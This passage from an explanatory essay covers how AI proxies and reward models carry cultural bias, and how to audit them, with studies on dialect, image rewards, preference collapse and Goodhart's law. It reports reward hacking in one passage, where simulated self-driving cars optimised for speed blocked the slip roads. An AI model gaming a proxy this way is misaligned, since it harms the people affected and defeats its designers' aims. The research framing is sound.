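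A chatbot that answers in mainstream English isn't necessarily failing the user. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. It is harder to defend misjudging which answer is better because of how someone phrased the question.

### Filters for quality and toxicity

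Developers also use learned scores before a chatbot's training begins. A language model's training text comes largely from the web, which contains a lot of spam and abuse, so developers often train a *quality filter* to decide which pages to keep. They commonly train a classifier to distinguish a trusted collection, such as encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the collection. This method uses resemblance to the collection as a proxy for usefulness.

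Suppose the web contains 1,000 useful pages in mainstream English and 1,000 equally useful pages in a dialect that encyclopedias rarely use. If the training-data filter keeps 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, the dialect's share of the useful pages falls from half to a quarter. The filter violates measurement invariance because it scores equally useful pages differently depending on their dialect. The base model then learns less about the dialect, and any reward model built on it inherits the gap.

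Toxicity scores have a similar history. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labelled offensive (cited in Mire et al.). Raters from outside the community may not recognise when friends are joking. A classifier trained on such labels removes harmless text in the dialect if developers use it as a filter. If they use it as a reward, the chatbot learns to avoid the dialect.

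Dialect still affects how models score text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared mainstream and dialect versions of the same texts and found that the sentiment labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs. A sentiment score that changes with a remark's dialect has the same defect as a toxicity score that does, although the two measure different things.

More dialect text would help, but perhaps not in proportion to the amount added. Elle measured how training on a given text would change the weights of nine base models. The changes from two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, were less similar than the changes from two unrelated texts in mainstream English. What a model learns from a problem in one dialect may therefore carry over poorly to the other.

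Christian and colleagues cite research showing that filtering dangerous material out of the training text makes models harder to misuse. Developers would lose that benefit if they removed filters altogether. They could instead keep the filters and check how much harmless text from each community the filters remove.

### Scores for images and video

Developers often train image and video generators on scores for visual appeal. To produce these scores, they show raters two images for the same caption, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnic bias from the raters' choices through the reward models to the finished videos.

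The first analysis used comparisons in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, a widely used collection of raters' choices, raters favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities. In another collection, Pick-a-Pic, they favoured the woman for 11 of 18. The reward models trained on these collections gave higher scores to the gender that the raters had favoured. For captions such as "a Latino person is baking", HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average, while PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored them 0.12 lower. HPSv2.1, whose training data isn't public, scored them 0.10 lower.

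A man and a woman match the word "person" equally well, so a score that favours one of them applies an embedded value about who normally bakes or drives, or whom people like to look at.

Cai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same video generator and counted who appeared in its videos across 42 activities. They measured the share of men using prompts that named an ethnicity but not a gender, and the share of white people using prompts that named neither.

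| Reward used to train the video generator | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | 69% | 88% |

The shares are calculated from the researchers' bias scores. Their ethnicity score compares each group with an equal split among only the groups that appeared, so the raw scores aren't comparable between rows. The reward models substantially changed the gender balance but barely changed the dominance of white people. A slight preference for women in their scores was enough to shift the gender balance by 20 points or more, because training can amplify small preferences. The reward models had only small ethnic preferences, so most of the ethnic imbalance came from the original generator.

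A further experiment gives clearer evidence that the comparisons caused the change in gender. Cai and colleagues built two sets of 2.94 million image pairs, each pair showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One set always marked the man as better, and the other always marked the woman as better. Training with the first set produced 98% men. Training with the second still produced 65% men, so even a reward that always favoured women didn't fully reverse the generator's original tendency to produce men.

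These figures are limited because other AI models did the counting and sorted everyone by appearance into two genders and seven ethnic groups. The models' labels matched human judgements well for gender but less well for ethnicity.

### Would a broader pool of raters solve the problem?

Hiring raters who resemble the people who will use the system should help when the original raters came from a few places or shared a misunderstanding. For example, speakers of African American Language are less likely to mistake a joke in that language for an insult. Li and colleagues suspect that the large gaps by religion and location reflect where companies recruit their raters.

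But recruiting a broader pool of raters can't give both communities the answers they prefer if the developer still fits one score. In the example of blunt and tactful answers, community B supplied 40% of the raters. If the developer raises this to 50%, 55% of all raters still choose the blunt answer, so the chatbot still learns to be blunt. It learns to be tactful only if B supplies more than 60% of the raters, and then people in A get answers that most of them like less.

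Developers could instead change how they fit the score. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that represented different groups and trained two reward models to score the answers in each pair more equally, while limiting how far the models moved from their original state. Averaged over nine traits, the widest gap between groups in agreement with users fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. Both models got worse at ordinary tasks, and the second model's score on ordinary chat, for example, fell from 91.6 to 81.8. Taken to the extreme, this method would treat all groups equally by giving every answer the same score, which would make the model useless.

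New raters also don't remove what the base model has already learned. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, it took about 100,000 comparisons to weaken a single difference between two base models. Correcting several such differences might take many more, and a developer would have to test the base model first to know which ones to look for.

### Rewards fitted to local users

A different reply is that cultural loading does little harm if the people who supply the choices are also the people who use the chatbot. If people in A like blunt answers and people in B like tactful ones, a separate reward model for each group could satisfy both. This argument is strong on matters of taste, where what users want is close to being the construct itself. A score fitted in A would work badly in B, but that doesn't matter if nobody in B uses it.

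The argument is weaker where users want something they can't easily judge. People in many countries mistakenly believe that liars look away. Local raters who share this belief could easily prefer a chatbot that told them to watch a suspect's eyes, and a reward fitted to their choices would train the chatbot to repeat the mistake.

Someone also has to decide who counts as local. A reward steered by country would still pool everyone's views within it, so a secular Egyptian would get the answers that most Egyptians prefer. An employer who relies on group averages similarly judges an applicant by other people's records. Developers who guess at a community's tastes can also get them wrong, as happened with the unpopular chatbot that used African American Language.

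A finer-grained approach is to describe each user to the reward model. This worked poorly in Elle's tests of older models, where adding a description of the user's group barely changed the scores and often made the match slightly worse. The models that Ghate and colleagues tested did better, choosing the right answer more than 99% of the time when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences. But when it contained the user's full profile of about 200 value statements, even the best model was right only about 75% of the time. The models could follow a preference but often failed to identify which one applied. Real conversations would probably be harder, because Ghate and colleagues kept only those that a strong model judged perfectly from the relevant preferences.

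Reward models may judge answers better if they reason about the culture first. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to write down what a good answer would look like in a given culture before choosing one, a method they call Think-as-Locals. It raised a small Qwen model's score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. Much of the gain probably came from the training data, because a rival method trained on the same data reached 75.5%. This is encouraging for communities with plenty of data, but a community that can supply only a few thousand comparisons would depend much more on what the base model had already learned about it from the web.

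## What happens when a loaded proxy is optimised

A reward model's mistakes may do little harm when people use it only to compare existing answers. Training a chatbot to maximise the reward model's scores is riskier, because training favours whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that raters saw. This problem is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

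Suppose a family's wellbeing is the sum of individual achievement, x, and care for kin, y. An advice program can measure only x, through wages and exam results. Three families are at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so ranking them by x also ranks them correctly by wellbeing. A fourth family follows the program's advice to raise x whatever happens to y, and ends up at (4.25, 0). It has the highest x of the four, but lower wellbeing than the family at (3, 3).

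### Why unmeasured features run down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a general model of such cases. True utility depends on a set of features of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up limited resources and has a minimum value. They prove that if a system maximises the proxy and settles in a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum.

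To prove this, suppose the system has settled at the proxy's maximum while some care for kin remains. Cutting that care slightly would free resources without lowering the proxy, which doesn't include care. Spending those resources on achievement would then raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through an example with two features, happiness and beauty. Achievement and care for kin can replace them without changing the arithmetic. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

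2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 units of each feature, for a utility of 6.64. The table shows one path that a family starting at (3, 3) could take if it maximised x.

| Stage | Achievement (x) | Care for kin (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
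| One unit of care given up | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Maximum x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of care adds 0.42 units of achievement, and giving up the last adds only 0.08, but a system that maximises x gives up both. The same advice leaves a family that starts at (2, 2) slightly better off, raising its utility from 4 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, but they can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they chose, overall utility eventually fell below its starting level.

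The theorem assumes that cutting one feature always frees resources for another. If grandparents look after the children while the parents work, cutting contact with the grandparents could lower achievement. A system that maximised achievement would then have a reason to preserve some of that contact.

### A floor that only some communities have

The lowest possible value of a feature can depend on local institutions. Suppose community A has public care for the elderly, which keeps y at 2 or above whatever families do, while in community B families provide all the care. The resource limit is the same in both, and every family starts at (3, 3).

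If families in A maximise x, they end up back where they began, at (4, 2) with a utility of 6. Families in B end up at (4.25, 0) and lose 1.75 in utility. A developer who tested the program only in A would find no lasting harm.

The proxy becomes culturally loaded only once people optimise it, so checking the measure beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem either. At the start, an x of 3 corresponds to a utility of 6 in both communities.

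### When optimisation leaves people worse off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. It assumes *Compactness*, which means roughly that, for any level of utility, continuing to change the world in one direction eventually exhausts the available resources or lowers utility below that level. If this holds, maximising an incomplete proxy will push utility below any given level, provided that some unmeasured feature can fall far enough.

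Neth objects that this proviso may not hold. The family that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, yet its utility rises, because care can't fall below zero. He also objects that Compactness rules out any limit to how bad things can get. For example, he replaces x + y with

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which ranks every state in the same order but never falls below zero. Maximising x leads to the same poor result, although Compactness no longer holds. So the condition can hold when optimisation does no harm and fail when it does.

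Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest achievable utility, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If so, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

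In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both families, because the best state includes 3.32 units of care. Actual Balance holds only for the family that starts at (3, 3). Neither condition requires measuring utility numerically, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are worse than the present.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By the first theorem, optimisation drives the unmeasured features to their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. It is still useful because it gives a developer reason to ask whether people rely on something the proxy leaves out. People in A and B could answer differently about care for kin.

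Neth also suggests comparing the loss from using a proxy with the loss from measuring what it leaves out. Maximising x gives a utility 2.4 below the best achievable, so measuring care as well would be worthwhile if doing so lowered utility by less than 2.4.

These results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. A family that stopped optimising after using up its spare resources would be better off than when it started.

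### How a majority taste takes over

A reward model can represent everyone's choices accurately and still produce a chatbot that serves only the majority. In the earlier example, 60% of raters chose a blunt answer over a tactful one, so the blunt answer scored ln 1.5, or about 0.4, higher. Developers usually train the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. The penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

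starting probability × exp(reward / β).

If the starting model favours neither answer and β is 1, the odds of a blunt answer are 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' 60 to 40. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot is blunt 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80 to 20 preference becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

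Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*. They also show that the starting model's habits influence the result, as the formula implies for the same 60 to 40 preference:

| Blunt answers from the starting model | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
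| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

When the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, the optimised model follows the majority's taste, even if the starting model was usually tactful. A strong penalty preserves the starting model's habits even where the raters prefer something else. An answer that the starting model never gives will never appear, however many raters would have liked it.

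These figures assume that training reaches the optimum and that the reward model captures the raters' choices exactly. Developers often stop training early, which makes the result less lopsided. Xiao and colleagues add that a β below 1 may partly correct a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale. But they cite earlier findings that language models often give the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

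Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better, because without any penalty even a 51 to 49 preference would lead to the same answer every time. A developer who only removed the penalty would therefore make the collapse worse.

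### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, equal to the average of −log(probability). The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), so a 60 to 40 preference between two answers makes the model produce them in the same ratio, whatever probabilities the starting model gave them.

The pure form of this method produced nonsense, including an answer that repeated the word "thank" over and over. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on one small language model and 41% on another, though the text became somewhat less fluent.

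Slocum and colleagues weight variety and closeness to the starting model separately, so developers can choose a point in between. With an even-handed starting model and a variety weight of 0.5, for example, a 60 to 40 preference would become 69 to 31. Their best results came from settings that stopped short of full matching, perhaps because some disagreement is noise. In the data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and a chatbot that reproduced careless choices would be worse for everyone.

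Matching also has a drawback when the disagreement is real. Community A supplied 60% of the raters, and 80% of people in A but only 30% in B preferred blunt answers. If the users have the same mix of tastes, a chatbot that is blunt 98% of the time gives their preferred style to 79% of people in A and 31% in B. One that is blunt 60% of the time satisfies 56% in A and 46% in B. B gains, but the share of satisfied users overall falls from 60% to 52%, because the chatbot varies its style regardless of who is asking.

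A chatbot that adapted to each user would avoid this trade-off, but one-sided training can also damage its ability to adapt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained language models on questions about everyday decisions, always favouring one side of a cultural divide such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, even on topics the training had not covered.

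The models mostly lost the ability to tell which answer matched the other side's view. Dierking and colleagues then trained one model further to match answers to views. Its ability to do this, and to take either side when instructed, rose from near zero to over 90%, while it mostly kept its default preference. The main experiments used completely one-sided data, so the effects are probably weaker in commercial chatbots, whose training combines many aims.

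The researchers also tested a method that lets developers set how often each view should appear by default, which still requires someone to choose the target mix. In a preliminary test, the method moved the mix of views on one cultural divide closer to the target while training increased the reward on another divide.

### Proxies that leave something out and proxies that only correlate

Achievement is part of the imaginary family's wellbeing, so maximising it at least produces some of what the family wants. Many proxies have no value in themselves. A steady gaze, for example, isn't part of honesty and at best accompanies it in some places. Neth points out that the first theorem covers these proxies too. If utility depended only on x and the proxy only on y, maximising y would drive x to its minimum and leave nothing of value.

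*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a *base policy*, meaning an ordinary pattern of behaviour. It defines *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy in a way that produces a lower true reward than the base policy did.

In one example, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

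The correlation held only for ordinary driving, in which cars rarely stay stopped on a slip road. A culturally loaded proxy can fail even without optimisation, if a developer moves the system to another community.

### When optimisation is safe

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be safe if the new behaviour stays close enough to the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

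true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)].

D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the system's behaviour departs from the base policy's. If the system always does something the base policy did half the time, D is 1, and if the base policy did it once in a hundred times, D is 99.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. The formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation if D is 1, but it does not guarantee any gain if D is 4. A developer also needs to know r for the people the system will affect, because they can't infer r in B from an r of 0.8 in A.

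The researchers tested penalties for departing from the base policy in five settings. In every setting, optimisation lowered the true reward below the base policy's when there was no penalty and improved it with the best penalty.

In a simulation of diabetes care, where the proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin, penalising changes to individual doses didn't help because small changes added up to dangerous blood sugar levels. Penalising departures in the patient's overall condition worked much better. In a test on chatbots that give single answers, a chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty. The "true" reward in that test was the score from a larger reward model, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the answers.

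Another approach, proposed by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is to hold the unmeasured features constant. A family at (3, 3) could then raise x to 3.58 and reach a utility of 6.58, close to the best achievable. But this is hard to do without measuring those features.

They also show that developers can keep increasing utility by updating the proxy as circumstances change. At (4, 2), a small amount of resources adds four times as much utility when a family spends it on care as on achievement, so a good proxy would now include care. Neth objects that this requires the developer to know how much every feature matters in every state, and a developer who knew that would hardly need a proxy.

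Neth more modestly suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult to tell, because harm may take time to appear or may have other causes. The answer also depends on whom the developer asks, because in the example only families in B end up worse off.

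## How to audit a proxy

An audit is a planned search for faults that ordinary testing misses, such as the harm that the imaginary family advice program did only in community B. The order of the steps matters. For example, an auditor who looks for a fairer model before checking the labels might reject the best candidate because it disagrees with bad labels.

| Step | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets | How it can fail |
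|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the assumption | The purpose of the system | A written link between construct and proxy | People mean different things by the construct |
| 2. Test invariance | Scores, group membership and another measure of the construct | The gap between people who are equal on the construct | The other measure is loaded too |
| 3. Audit the label | The model's scores and a better-measured outcome | The average outcome at each score, by group | The better outcome has the same fault |
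| 4. Look for features that stand in for a group | The model, its features and group membership | A list of such features and a remedy | The remedy suits a different fault |
| 5. Search for alternatives | Many trained models and unused data | An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity | The small disparity is luck |

### Step 1: Write down the assumption

In the imaginary interview program, the construct is honesty and the proxy is a steady gaze. Using this proxy assumes that honest candidates hold the interviewer's gaze more often than dishonest ones, and that equally honest candidates hold it equally often wherever they grew up. An auditor can test each assumption separately.

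Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case where writing down an assumption might have prevented harm. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The calculation relied on the assumption that one window contains one month's pay, which is false for many people with irregular paydays. The developers could have found this out by moving the window a few days and checking whether anyone's measured income changed.

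One check tests a proxy's *reliability*, which is whether it gives the same result when what it is meant to measure hasn't changed. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven kinds of *validity*. The weakest is face validity, which means the results look plausible. The gaze program would pass this test in most countries, because most people believe that liars look away. Discriminant validity is more useful for finding cultural loading. A measure lacks it if it tracks something other than the construct, as gaze would if it revealed a candidate's community better than their honesty. Consequential validity covers what happens once people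 use the measure. Some schools used the teacher scores to decide whom to fire, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

This first step fails if nobody settles what the construct means. Honesty might mean not stealing, not exaggerating on a CV, or telling a manager bad news. Jacobs and Wallach don't require everyone to agree on one meaning, but the developer has to say which one the system should measure. Otherwise the developer can explain away any bad result by switching to another meaning.

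### Step 2: Compare people who are equal on the construct

The usual test of invariance is a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of a yes-or-no result:

logit P(X) = a + bT + cG + dTG.

Here X is a steady gaze, T is 1 for honest candidates and 0 for dishonest ones, and G is 1 for community A and 0 for B. The coefficient c is the gap in X between the communities among dishonest candidates, and d is how much that gap differs among honest ones. If the measure is invariant, c and d are both zero.

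| Candidates who hold the gaze | A | B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% (odds of 4) | 40% (odds of 0.67) | 6 |
| Dishonest | 40% (odds of 0.67) | 20% (odds of 0.25) | 2.67 |

So c is ln 2.67, or 0.98, and d is ln(6/2.67), or 0.81. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (Scott, Fayers and colleagues, 2010) cites research that treats odds ratios above 2 or below 0.5 as large enough to matter in practice. The gaze program exceeds that limit in both rows.

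Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 people per group. If 90% of the 200 candidates from each community were honest, the gap among honest candidates would be unmistakable. But each community would have only 20 dishonest candidates, so chance could easily explain the gap among them. In very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Testing many questions also produces false alarms, because about five in every 100 fair questions will look unfair at the usual 5% threshold.

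Nobody can observe T, so test designers usually match people by their total score instead. An employer might match candidates by other signs of honesty, such as whether their CVs agree with official records, but those signs may be culturally loaded as well.

*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) uses a five-question test to show what can go wrong. At equal ability, one group finds the first three questions just as hard as everyone else does, but finds the last two easier by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. To compare the groups, the tester has to assume that at least one question, called an *anchor*, is fair.

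| Anchor | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Group's estimated average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (really fair) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Correct |
| Question 5 (not fair) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 too high |

Both rows predict the same answers, so collecting more answers can't show which is right. One solution is to assume that most questions are fair and choose the row whose differences, ignoring their signs, have the smallest total. That gives the correct result here because three of the five questions are fair.

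But a test written in one community could put outsiders at a similar disadvantage on every question. If all five questions were harder by 0.8 for children from B, an auditor using this method would conclude that the questions were fair and that the children from B were less able. The school board's study in the Chicago case had the same weakness, because it compared the question about fighting only with the rest of the test.

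A question can also fail the test and still be fair. Men and women with the same overall physical functioning might answer a question about carrying heavy objects differently because of a real difference in strength. Wallin and Huang therefore treat a failed test as a reason to inspect the question, not as proof of bias.

### Step 3: Check the label against a better outcome

After the hospital study, some of its researchers and others wrote a guide for organisations that use such algorithms. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) recommends that an organisation start by listing every algorithm it uses and putting a senior person in charge of the list. The organisation should then screen each algorithm for bias, retrain or stop using those that fail, and set up a permanent team to document and re-audit the rest.

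To screen an algorithm, the auditor first identifies the decision it informs. She then writes down the *ideal target*, which is what the algorithm should predict for that decision, and the *actual target*, which is the label it does predict. For example, a clinic may want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records show only who missed one. A patient whose bus didn't come is recorded the same way as one who chose not to go. The label is therefore culturally loaded wherever some communities have worse transport than others.

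Next, the auditor draws a graph with people's scores on the horizontal axis, the average of a better-measured outcome on the vertical axis, and a separate line for each group. If the label is sound, the lines coincide. In the example of Ruth and Dana, they would be far apart. If the graph is unclear, she can run a statistical test on the people above the cut-off for getting help. According to the playbook, no basic check can reveal a badly chosen label, because somebody has to say what the algorithm should have predicted.

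The right comparison also depends on the decision. When an emergency department decides whom to examine first, a missed heart attack may be fatal, while an unnecessary quick examination does little harm. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore concentrated on missed cases in an audit of emergency triage. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they most wanted to catch, and the existing triage rules caught these conditions more often in white patients than in black patients.

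The simplest repair is to retrain the model on the better outcome, as the researchers did with chronic conditions in the hospital study. Sometimes the data on that outcome don't exist. One organisation wanted to find people with high blood sugar, but many patients had never been tested. A model that treated them as healthy would have overlooked people who couldn't get to a doctor. The organisation instead trained its model only on patients with test results, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. The results would also help check the model's predictions for untested patients, who may differ from the patients it was trained on.

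This step fails when the better outcome has the same fault as the label. Even blood pressure readings exist only for patients who come in, so the playbook recommends several measures, which should have different weaknesses. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores from COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would probably agree with scores from other tools based on arrests. That agreement would provide no evidence about undetected crime.

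### Step 4: Find features that stand in for a group

The auditor now tries to predict group membership from the model's features, alone and in combination, and checks which of the predictive features or combinations affect the model's output. Software can do much of this. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a method that finds the parts of a model that both predict group membership and affect the output, then repairs those a person judges inappropriate. That judgement depends on which definition of a group proxy the person accepts.

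Removing a suspicious feature can increase disparity. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two features were both associated with group membership and predicted the outcome mainly in combination. Removing one and retraining the model raised the measured disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%.

Dropping features can also discard useful information. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that removes proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning the contentious features would. The developer includes the protected trait when fitting the model, then averages it out when making predictions.

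The two firms in the earlier lateness example were extreme cases, so imagine a third firm between them. Living far away adds ten percentage points to an employee's chance of a recorded late arrival. Belonging to group B also adds ten, because supervisors report people from B more readily. The rates are 10% for people in A who live nearby, 20% for people in A who live far away, 20% for people in B who live nearby and 30% for people in B who live far away. As before, the groups are equal in size, 80% of A live nearby and 80% of B live far away. The developer fits

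chance of lateness = 10 + 10 × (lives far away) + 10 × (belongs to B).

To score a new applicant, the developer replaces the last term with its average, which is 5 points for everybody.

| Method | Prediction for near | Prediction for far | B's average prediction minus A's | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the group | 12% | 28% | 9.6 points | 16 |
| Leave out the group and the postcode | 20% | 20% | 0 | 80 |
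| Include the group, then average it out | 15% | 25% | 6 points | 25 |

The last column shows the error relative to the recorded rate for people of the same group and distance. When the developer leaves out only the group, the postcode gets a weight of 16 points, ten for the journey and six for indicating who belongs to B. Averaging the group out removes only those six points. People in B still get higher predictions on average because more of them have long journeys, and the firm has to decide whether that is acceptable.

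The method can make matters worse if the fault is in the feature. Suppose an interview scores everyone in B ten points too low, the groups are equally able, and the developer has perfect records of past workers' ability. With the reliability of 0.8 used earlier, a model trained without group data rates people in B 6.7 points below equally able people in A. Averaging the group out widens the gap to 8 points, because the model gives the interview more weight without correcting B's scores. To correct a culturally loaded feature like this, the developer would have to adjust scores by group, which the law may forbid.

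Pope and Sydnor's method needs data on the protected trait for training but not for scoring anyone, so two people with the same features get the same prediction. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) propose two statistical corrections to remove both the direct effect of race and its effect through other features. They argue that these corrections uphold the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because they don't treat individuals differently by race. They report that, in a test on New York City pretrial data, both substantially reduced the number of black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

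### Step 5: Search for an equally accurate alternative

Models with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. Suppose 200 people from A and 200 from B apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. Both of these models are right about 80% of the applicants:

| | Qualified people rejected from A | Qualified people rejected from B | Unqualified people accepted from each group |
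|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Second model | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first model accepts 110 people from A and 90 from B, and the second accepts 100 from each. An employer that looked only for the most accurate model could end up with either. To find a model like the second deliberately, the developer trains many models with different features and settings, discards those whose accuracy is more than a small, fixed margin below the best, and picks the remaining one with the smallest disparity. In a US disparate impact case, a plaintiff could also use this model as the equally effective alternative needed in the last step.

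When a developer tests many models and chooses the one with the smallest measured disparity, that result is partly luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of ten percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates, each accepts about half of applicants, and the developer tests each on a fresh sample of 500 people per group. The smallest measured gap will be about two points. The developer should therefore test the chosen model again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

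A bad label also makes the search unreliable, because "equally accurate" means equally good at predicting the label. In the example of Ruth and Dana, the model that used only diagnoses would score as less accurate, and the developer would discard it.

Better data can sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness. Courts learn how defendants behave on bail only if a judge releases them, so the records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the fact that New York City assigns bail judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the people lenient judges release help show how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The paper measures how the algorithm's inputs differ between groups among people who would behave the same way, which amounts to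 testing the features for invariance. Removing those differences eliminated the measured discrimination and made the predictions more accurate.

### Probing a reward model

A reward model will score any text, so an auditor can write texts to test it. The most direct test uses *matched pairs*, two texts that differ in only one respect. To test for bias against a dialect, the auditor writes each of a set of answers in two dialects and counts how often each dialect scores higher. If the two versions of each answer are equally good, neither dialect should score consistently higher.

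When two answers in a pair follow different customs, people who know the local custom have to decide which one is right. For example, one answer might advise a wedding guest to bring cash and the other to bring a wrapped present. A good reward model should score the cash answer higher for some weddings and the present answer higher for others.

It is hard to change one feature of a text while keeping everything else the same. The dialect translations described earlier preserved the meaning but sounded unnatural to many speakers. Even replacing a pronoun can require other changes. In one set of 240 pairs, replacing "she" or "he" with "they" also meant changing the verb in 34 pairs, for example from "was" to "were". *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that reward models scored those 34 pairs differently from the rest when the comparison was between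 "they" and "she".

Matched pairs test only what the auditor thought of. To look for surprises, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as a candidate for the greatest thing ever. The vocabularies had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 entries, including fragments of words and code. This was the study in which "Love" topped one list and "Freedom" another.

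The lowest-scoring words were more worrying. One model gave some of its lowest scores to slurs, words for violence and the word "blacks". Another gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appear more often in answers that raters reject, for example because those answers contain abuse, and that the model learns to penalise the words themselves.

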